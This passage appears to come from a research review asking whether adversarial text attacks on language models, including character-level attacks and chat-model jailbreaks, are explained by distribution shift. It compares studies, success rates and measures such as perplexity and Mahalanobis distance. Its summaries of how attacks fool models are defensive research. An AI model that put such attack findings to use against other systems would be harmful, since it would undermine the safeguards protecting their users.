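| Collection | Altered problems | Gemma 4 (31B) | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GPT-OSS (120B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 732 | 74.2 | 80.6 | 87.8 |
| MAWPS | 1,597 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 98.8 |
| MultiArith | 570 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 100.0 |

Barker and colleagues report the GSM8K results as drops of 12 to 26 points from 100%. This overstates the effect, because only GPT-OSS had answered the original versions of all 732 problems correctly. Gemma had scored 81% and DeepSeek-R1 83% on the full sample of 2,000 GSM8K problems, so they would probably have missed some of the 732 originals. Even GPT-OSS might not get every problem right a second time. Rerunning all three models on the originals would give a fair baseline.

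The difference between the collections is more informative. All three are public, so models could have memorised any of them. If correct answers came mainly from recall, new numbers should have caused many errors on all three, but they caused few on the shorter problems. This suggests that difficulty matters, though models may solve easy problems by calculation and rely on recall for harder ones. Faulty problems may also explain some of the errors on GSM8K. The checks rejected 61% of the GSM8K problems but only 6% and 4% of those in the other two collections, and no one systematically checked the remaining problems by hand.

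### Separating memorisation from difficulty

A better test would control what the model had memorised. Researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data included the original problems, then test both copies on the originals and the variants. Suppose the copy that saw the problems scores 90% on the originals and 78% on the variants, while the other scores 80% and 74%. The second copy can't have memorised anything, so its 6-point drop measures the extra difficulty of the variants. The effect of memorisation is what remains of the first copy's drop:

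$$(90 - 78) - (80 - 74) = 6 \text{ points}$$

Another approach is to use a task of constant difficulty that has no published answers to memorise. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026), models counted the items in a list. The format and the range of list lengths stayed the same, but the kind of item varied between cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers and emojis. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst kinds of item was 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Some kinds of item take more tokens to write, but when the prompts had equal numbers of tokens, every model's gap was above 25 points.

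Neither memorised answers nor the number of steps in the task can explain these differences. Distribution shift could, since people presumably write lists of cities more often than lists of chemicals, but Ríos-García and colleagues did not measure how common each kind was in any training data. They did find that the later stages of training matter. Models given the same kind of further training on different data had trouble with different kinds of item, even though none of the data concerned counting. A measure of distribution shift based only on pretraining text would miss this effect.

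### Measures that disagree

After choosing a training distribution, we still have to choose a measure. Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who developed the Charmer attack, illustrate the problem with three short sentences and their perplexity under GPT-2. The last column gives the number of characters that differ from the first sentence.

| Sentence | Perplexity | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| This film is good | 136.60 | – |
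| This film is bad | 237.38 | 3 |
| This film is goodd | 1044.97 | 1 |

The typo is the smaller edit and leaves the meaning intact, yet on a logarithmic scale it raises perplexity almost four times as much as the edit that reverses the review. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a poor guide to whether a reader would notice or object to an edit. It may still be a good measure of distribution shift, because "goodd" is rare in written English. An edit that preserves the correct answer can therefore move a text much further from the training distribution than one that reverses it.

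Higher perplexity doesn't reliably go with more successful attacks either. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the average perplexity of the texts that different attacks produced against BERT. On film-review sentences, CWBA's texts averaged 1,207 and the attack succeeded 73% of the time, while TextGrad's averaged 335 and it succeeded 94% of the time. On AG News, they compared two character-level attacks. Charmer's texts averaged 161 with a success rate of 98.5%, and DeepWordBug's averaged 483 with a success rate of 60.5%. The attacks differ in how thoroughly they search, so these comparisons don't show the effect of perplexity alone. BERT was also trained on different text than GPT-2, so text that is improbable under GPT-2 may not be unusual for BERT.

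Measures taken from the same model can disagree too. Suresh and colleagues compared the energy score, Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of the model's predictions on their small story model. The table shows how these measures correlate on the same texts.

| Pair of measures | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and entropy | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Energy and Mahalanobis | −0.07 | 0.66 |
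| Entropy and Mahalanobis | 0.06 | 0.37 |

At the lower typo rate, each measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in any other. The measures correlate more strongly when the text is badly damaged, but adversarial edits are usually small. Two researchers using different measures on the same model and the same edited texts could therefore pick out different texts as the most unusual.

Even when the measure is just a sentence's probability, the result depends on which model computes it. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, compared nine language models, from counts of word pairs to BERT and GPT-2, and asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to come across. For random pairs of eight-word Reddit sentences, the models mostly favoured the same sentence and predicted people's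 choices about equally well.

Golan and colleagues then searched for controversial sentence pairs, on which two models strongly disagreed. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 gave the second sentence a higher log-probability (−32.3 against −50.7), while ELECTRA, another pretrained model, favoured the first (−38.5 against −58.3). All ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. But Vernon Roche is a video game character, and a question about him may be typical of web text, so people's judgments don't directly measure a training distribution either.

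The search could also create new sentences by replacing words. Starting from "Luke has a ton of experience with winning", it produced "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". ELECTRA assigned this sentence at least as high a probability as the original, while GPT-2 assigned it a much lower one. When people had to choose between a natural sentence and an altered version like this, they generally preferred the natural one, even when the better models gave the altered version at least as high a probability.

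This matters for adversarial text because attacks also search for unusual word combinations. Two language models may give similar scores to ordinary sentences but different scores to the text an attack finds, so testing a measure on random text does not show that it works on adversarial examples.

### The danger of circularity

The distribution-shift explanation can easily become impossible to refute because there are so many distributions and measures to choose from. In the simplest case, someone says that a model failed because the input was out-of-distribution, when the only evidence for that is the failure itself. Someone could make this mistake with the counting results by claiming that the items a model counts badly must be far from its training data, without separately measuring how far they are.

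Choosing the measure after seeing the failures leads to a milder version of the same problem. Three training distributions and four measures give twelve combinations. If each had a 5% chance of appearing to predict failure by accident, and the accidents were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

Suresh and colleagues ran a similar risk by selecting internal features that correlated with successful adversarial prompts. Their count of all active features was also higher for successful prompts, and it is better evidence because it involved no such selection.

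To avoid circularity, researchers need to measure the shift without using the tested model's errors. They can do this most directly with a model whose training data they control. With the small story model, for example, Suresh and colleagues could call misspelled stories out-of-distribution before running any test. When the training data are secret, word counts from a large independent collection can substitute. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built an n-gram model from a trillion tokens and found that effective attacks on chat models tend to contain rare word pairs. The counts don't depend on whether an attack works, but they only approximate any particular chat model's training data.

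Besides using an independent measure, researchers have to name the training distribution and the measure before they look at the errors, and score the edits that failed to fool the model as well as those that succeeded. The distribution-shift explanation can then be shown wrong if the model handles texts far from its training data correctly or fails on texts close to it. Both have happened. Very rare words barely lowered average accuracy in the grammar tests by White and Arase, and the DA³ attack fooled BERT with texts that were ordinary by Mahalanobis distance. Another measure might have given a different result, but that only defends the explanation if the other measure also predicts failures that nobody has yet observed.

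## Natural distribution shift compared with adversarial edits

Distribution shift also arises without an attacker, for example when people use a model trained on encyclopedia articles to answer questions about product reviews. If adversarial edits work by moving texts away from the training data, models that perform well under natural distribution shift should also resist adversarial edits.

Raw scores are a poor test of whether models that withstand natural shift also withstand attacks, because better models tend to score higher on everything. A fairer test is to compare models that are equally accurate on ordinary text and check whether those that do unusually well under natural shift also do unusually well under attack.

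### Question answering on new sources of text

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested over 100 models on SQuAD, a task in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. They built four new test sets from other Wikipedia articles, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. To vary only the source of the text, they matched the original passage lengths and gave the crowdworkers who wrote and answered the questions nearly the same instructions and interface.

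The researchers scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of the correct one. On average, models lost 3.8 points on the New York Times set, 14.0 on the Reddit set and 17.4 on the Amazon set. Members of the research team who answered about 1,000 questions from each set lost at most 3 points, so the new questions were not much harder for people.

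Miller and colleagues also tested the models on an existing attack, which adds a distracting sentence to the passage without changing the correct answer. One version tries up to five sentences and keeps the one that gives the model its lowest score. The other picks one of them at random.

For each test set, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's new score from its original SQuAD score. The table shows the line's slope for F1, and R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for. Exact match is stricter than F1 because it counts only answers identical to a reference answer.

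| Test set | Slope, F1 | R², F1 | R², exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Added sentence, random | 1.48 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Added sentence, worst of five | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Models that did better on the original test also did better on every other test, including the adversarial ones. But the original F1 score predicted performance on new sources of text better than performance on the adversarial tests, so models with similar original scores differed more in how they handled the added sentence than in how they handled new sources of text.

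The looser fit doesn't show that adversarial errors have a different cause. Some of the looseness comes from the search, which picks a different worst sentence for each model. Choosing the sentence at random raised R² from 0.73 to 0.79. The gap also depends on the scoring, since by exact match the random sentence had an R² of 0.80, close to the 0.82 to 0.85 for the three new sources of text. However, outliers may have lowered those three figures, as one version of XLNet lost about 40 points of exact match on the New York Times.

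More importantly, each line relates one test set to the original, not to the other test sets. The shift explanation requires that models that did better than predicted on Amazon reviews also did better than predicted under attack, but Miller and colleagues did not report whether they did.

### Four kinds of test

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) compared natural shift with a wider range of tests. They fine-tuned 19 models of 60 million to 13 billion parameters and used a few others for particular experiments.

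- **Out-of-domain sets** come from a different source than the training data. For 14 pairs of training and test sets, at least one model scored over 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than 3 points on the new source.
- **Behavioural tests** check basic skills, such as handling negation. Models that detect duplicate questions all scored above 89% on the ordinary test, but one scored only 51% on these.
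- **Contrast sets** are groups of nearly identical texts with different correct answers. Flan-T5-11B answered whole groups correctly much less often than it answered the original texts correctly.
- **Attacks** included TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and two that change characters.

The study shows that success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on another. Models trained on MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, performed well on SNLI, which has the same task but uses sentences from image captions. But the best accuracy on the hardest part of ANLI, which people wrote to fool models, was 49.6%. The shift explanation could account for this if ANLI were further from the training data than SNLI, but Gupta and colleagues did not measure those distances. The contrast-set experiments relied mainly on one model, so the study doesn't rank all the models on all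 four kinds of test.

Natural shift sometimes lowered scores more than adversarial edits did. Among accurate reading-comprehension models, the one that scored best with adversarially added sentences was 9.7 points below its ordinary score. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the gap was 24.9 points. However, NewsQA differs from SQuAD in more than its source, and Miller and colleagues note that human scores on the two differ by 10 points.

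The attack results also depend heavily on what counts as a success. By the usual measure, TextFooler succeeded on 94.9% of the MNLI examples that GPT-2 XL had answered correctly. When Gupta and colleagues counted only attacks that left the correct answer unchanged and that a separate detector missed, the success rate fell to 6%.

That figure understates the model's weakness, because the model still makes an error when a detector catches the edit. But GPT-4 judged that three of the five attacks changed the correct answer in about 40% of MNLI examples, and that BAE did so even more often. GPT-4 was wrong in an estimated 10% to 20% of cases. Even allowing for those errors, invalid attacks must account for some of the apparent contrast between good performance on new sources and poor performance under attack.

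### Larger and newer models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, with 121 models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5. Its adversarial tests use texts that others had already altered, so the edits were not tailored to each model. Its out-of-distribution test rewrites texts in styles such as Shakespearean or biblical English and adds typos and extra spaces.

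Across models, scores on the out-of-distribution and adversarial tests had a correlation of 0.75. This could reflect a common cause, but general ability could also produce it. Scores for factual accuracy and for writing secure code, which have no obvious connection, had a correlation of 0.73. The out-of-distribution test also includes some of the same kinds of edit as the adversarial one, and Deniz and colleagues did not control for accuracy on unaltered text.

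The connection is weaker among the best models, partly because they differ less from one another. The published scores of the top 20 give a correlation of about 0.52. Claude 4.5 had the lowest adversarial score of the 20, at 61.6, but ranked ninth on the out-of-distribution test with 88.1.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, did control for ordinary accuracy. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo 2 families, with up to 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on the ordinary test set and on seven others. They then predicted each score $s_d$ from the ordinary score $s_{\text{in}}$ and correlated what was left over:

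$$e_d = s_d - f_d(s_{\text{in}}), \qquad \rho_{1,2} = \mathrm{corr}(e_1, e_2)$$

A positive $\rho$ means that when a model did better than expected on one test set, it tended to do so on the other. The seven sets included ANLI and HANS, which researchers designed to exploit models' weaknesses, as well as sets that differ mainly in their source.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how scores on different test sets correlated. Scores on the same two sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. This is evidence against a single ability to handle distribution shift, but it doesn't show that adversarial tests are different, since correlations between the other sets were inconsistent too. The experiment followed each model through training instead of comparing finished models. Several models scored close to chance on HANS and ANLI, which leaves little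 real variation to correlate.

Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, likewise report that the relationship between the two kinds of robustness differs by model: none for Llama-2-7B, a negative one for Llama-2-13B and a positive one for Mixtral. Each result is based on only four test sets under three conditions. They also tried a method designed for natural shift, in which a model rewrites unfamiliar inputs to resemble familiar ones. It raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy on one adversarial test from 77.4% to 80.9%, but lowered Mixtral's from 80.2% to 69.2%.

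### Which features shift

Li and colleagues explain how natural and adversarial texts can both be out-of-distribution and still cause different errors. They distinguish three kinds of feature:

- Semantic features are relevant to the correct answer, such as praise in a film review.
- Background features are not, such as genre or writing style.
- Biased features predict the answer in the training data but not in general. People who wrote contradictions for one dataset often did so by adding a negation, so models learned to treat "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction.

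A change in the source of the text usually alters background features and can alter semantic ones. In test sets like HANS, biased features no longer predict the correct answer. Adversarial edits alter different features depending on the attack. Paraphrasing changes style, which is a background feature. Misspelling can turn a meaningful word into one the model has never seen, which Li and colleagues count as a semantic shift. Attacks that use the model's gradients tend to alter biased features, because attackers can use gradients to find the words the model relies on.

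A model could handle a new genre but fail when an edit removes one word it has learned to associate with the answer. Consistent with this, Hauser and colleagues found that attacks on news classifiers mostly removed words typical of the correct topic. Because a model could handle one kind of change and fail on another, its performance on one test set may not predict its performance on another.

On this account, the training data is still part of the cause, because models learn biased features from it, but distance from the training data does not by itself determine failure. Two texts could be equally far from the training data and differ in which features had changed. Researchers testing this account would have to identify the biased features before the attack to avoid circular reasoning.

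Li and colleagues treat all three kinds of test as covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for any given input does not. Attacks that change the correct answer fall outside that definition. Michel's *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) also groups changes of domain with changes to words and characters. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, instead treats resistance to attack and performance on new distributions as separate abilities that can conflict.

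### How training data affect vulnerability

If natural and adversarial failures have the same cause, training that reduces one should often reduce the other. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, found that adding data improved both accuracy on new domains and resistance to attack. This favours the shift account, because a larger training set covers more kinds of text, although more data may also improve a model in general. Filtering the training data had improved accuracy on new domains when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but it reduced that accuracy in question answering.

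In *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, Dang, Le and Le (2024) tried to predict vulnerability from the training data alone. They drew many small training sets from nine collections of text, fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa on each, and averaged the success rates of four attacks. They used a statistical model to predict that average from 13 properties of the training set. Its predictions for BERT were off by 4.5 percentage points on average for collections that were not used to fit it.

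Models trained on a more varied vocabulary were harder to attack. This supports the shift account, since an edit is less likely to introduce a word they haven't seen. The number of classes and the separation between them were also among the best predictors, but they support neither account. With more classes, for example, there are more wrong answers that would count as a successful attack. The effect of separation is unclear because the main text associates greater separation with robustness, while a figure caption associates it with vulnerability.

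Dang and colleagues did not include edit size among the 13 properties, so their results don't allow a direct comparison of the two accounts. With only nine collections, the apparent effect of a property such as the number of classes may also be due to other differences between the collections.

Additional training on related data can have the opposite effect from the one Gokhale and colleagues found. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained ten models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. They trained some versions on only 600 examples of the target task and others on 12,000 examples of a related task before the target task, a procedure called transfer learning.

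Transfer learning raised the average attack success rate in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and in 18 of those 25, ordinary accuracy rose too. For GPT-2 on gender bias, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, while attack success rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. The increase in attack success was usually smaller for larger models of the same family. Results were mixed for models with billions of parameters, which Turbal and colleagues trained with a method that adds a small set of new parameters.

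These results favour neither account. On a simple shift account, more related training data should have made the models less vulnerable. That account could still hold if the first task taught the models misleading associations, but Turbal and colleagues did not test for them. Edit size doesn't explain the change either, because both versions of each model faced the same attacks under the same rules.

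Deniz and colleagues report a more extreme effect of training. A Llama model's adversarial score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after developers trained it on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Deniz and colleagues attribute the drop to overconfident predictions that small changes easily upset. However, guessing should score between 33 and 50 on tasks with two or three possible answers, so a score of 2.6 suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form. In that case, the drop would be little evidence about either shift or edit size.

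### Correcting the average effect of rewording

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, reduced the harm from random, harmless changes to prompts without retraining the whole model. They start from the output $M_i(x)$ of some part of the model, such as its score for one possible answer. If $\delta$ is a random change to the input, its average effect on that output is

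$$B_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\,M_i(x+\delta) - M_i(x)\,\right]$$

The perturbation-induced bias is the average change that harmless edits to a prompt cause in a model's output. It would be zero if those edits raised and lowered the output by equal amounts on average. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its score is above zero, and a prompt scores 1.0 but its reworded versions average −0.5. The bias is −1.5, and subtracting it from the reworded versions' scores brings their average back to 1.0.

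Zhou and colleagues estimate the correction from pairs of original and altered prompts, without the correct answers. They tested it on classification tasks with two kinds of change. Format changes altered the layout of the prompt, and text changes added typos, markup, invisible characters or look-alike letters. The table shows averages across tasks, with losses and effects on unaltered prompts given as percentages of the model's original accuracy.

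| Model and change | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered | Effect on unaltered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The losses are not typical of all tasks, because Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks on which the changes had lowered accuracy by more than 1%. But the recovery shows that much of the damage was systematic. The correction lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts, so a general improvement in answering can't explain the gain. By contrast, the repair that Suresh and colleagues tested on noisy transcripts also helped on clean text.

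The result resembles what the shift account describes in one respect, since altered prompts move the model's outputs in a consistent direction. However, Zhou and colleagues measure that movement from the original prompt, not from the training data, so they distinguish it from distribution shift. They also did not compare edits of different sizes, so the gain favours neither account.

It is also uncertain how much the method would help against an attacker, because it corrects only the average effect of random changes, while an attacker searches for the rare changes that do the most harm.
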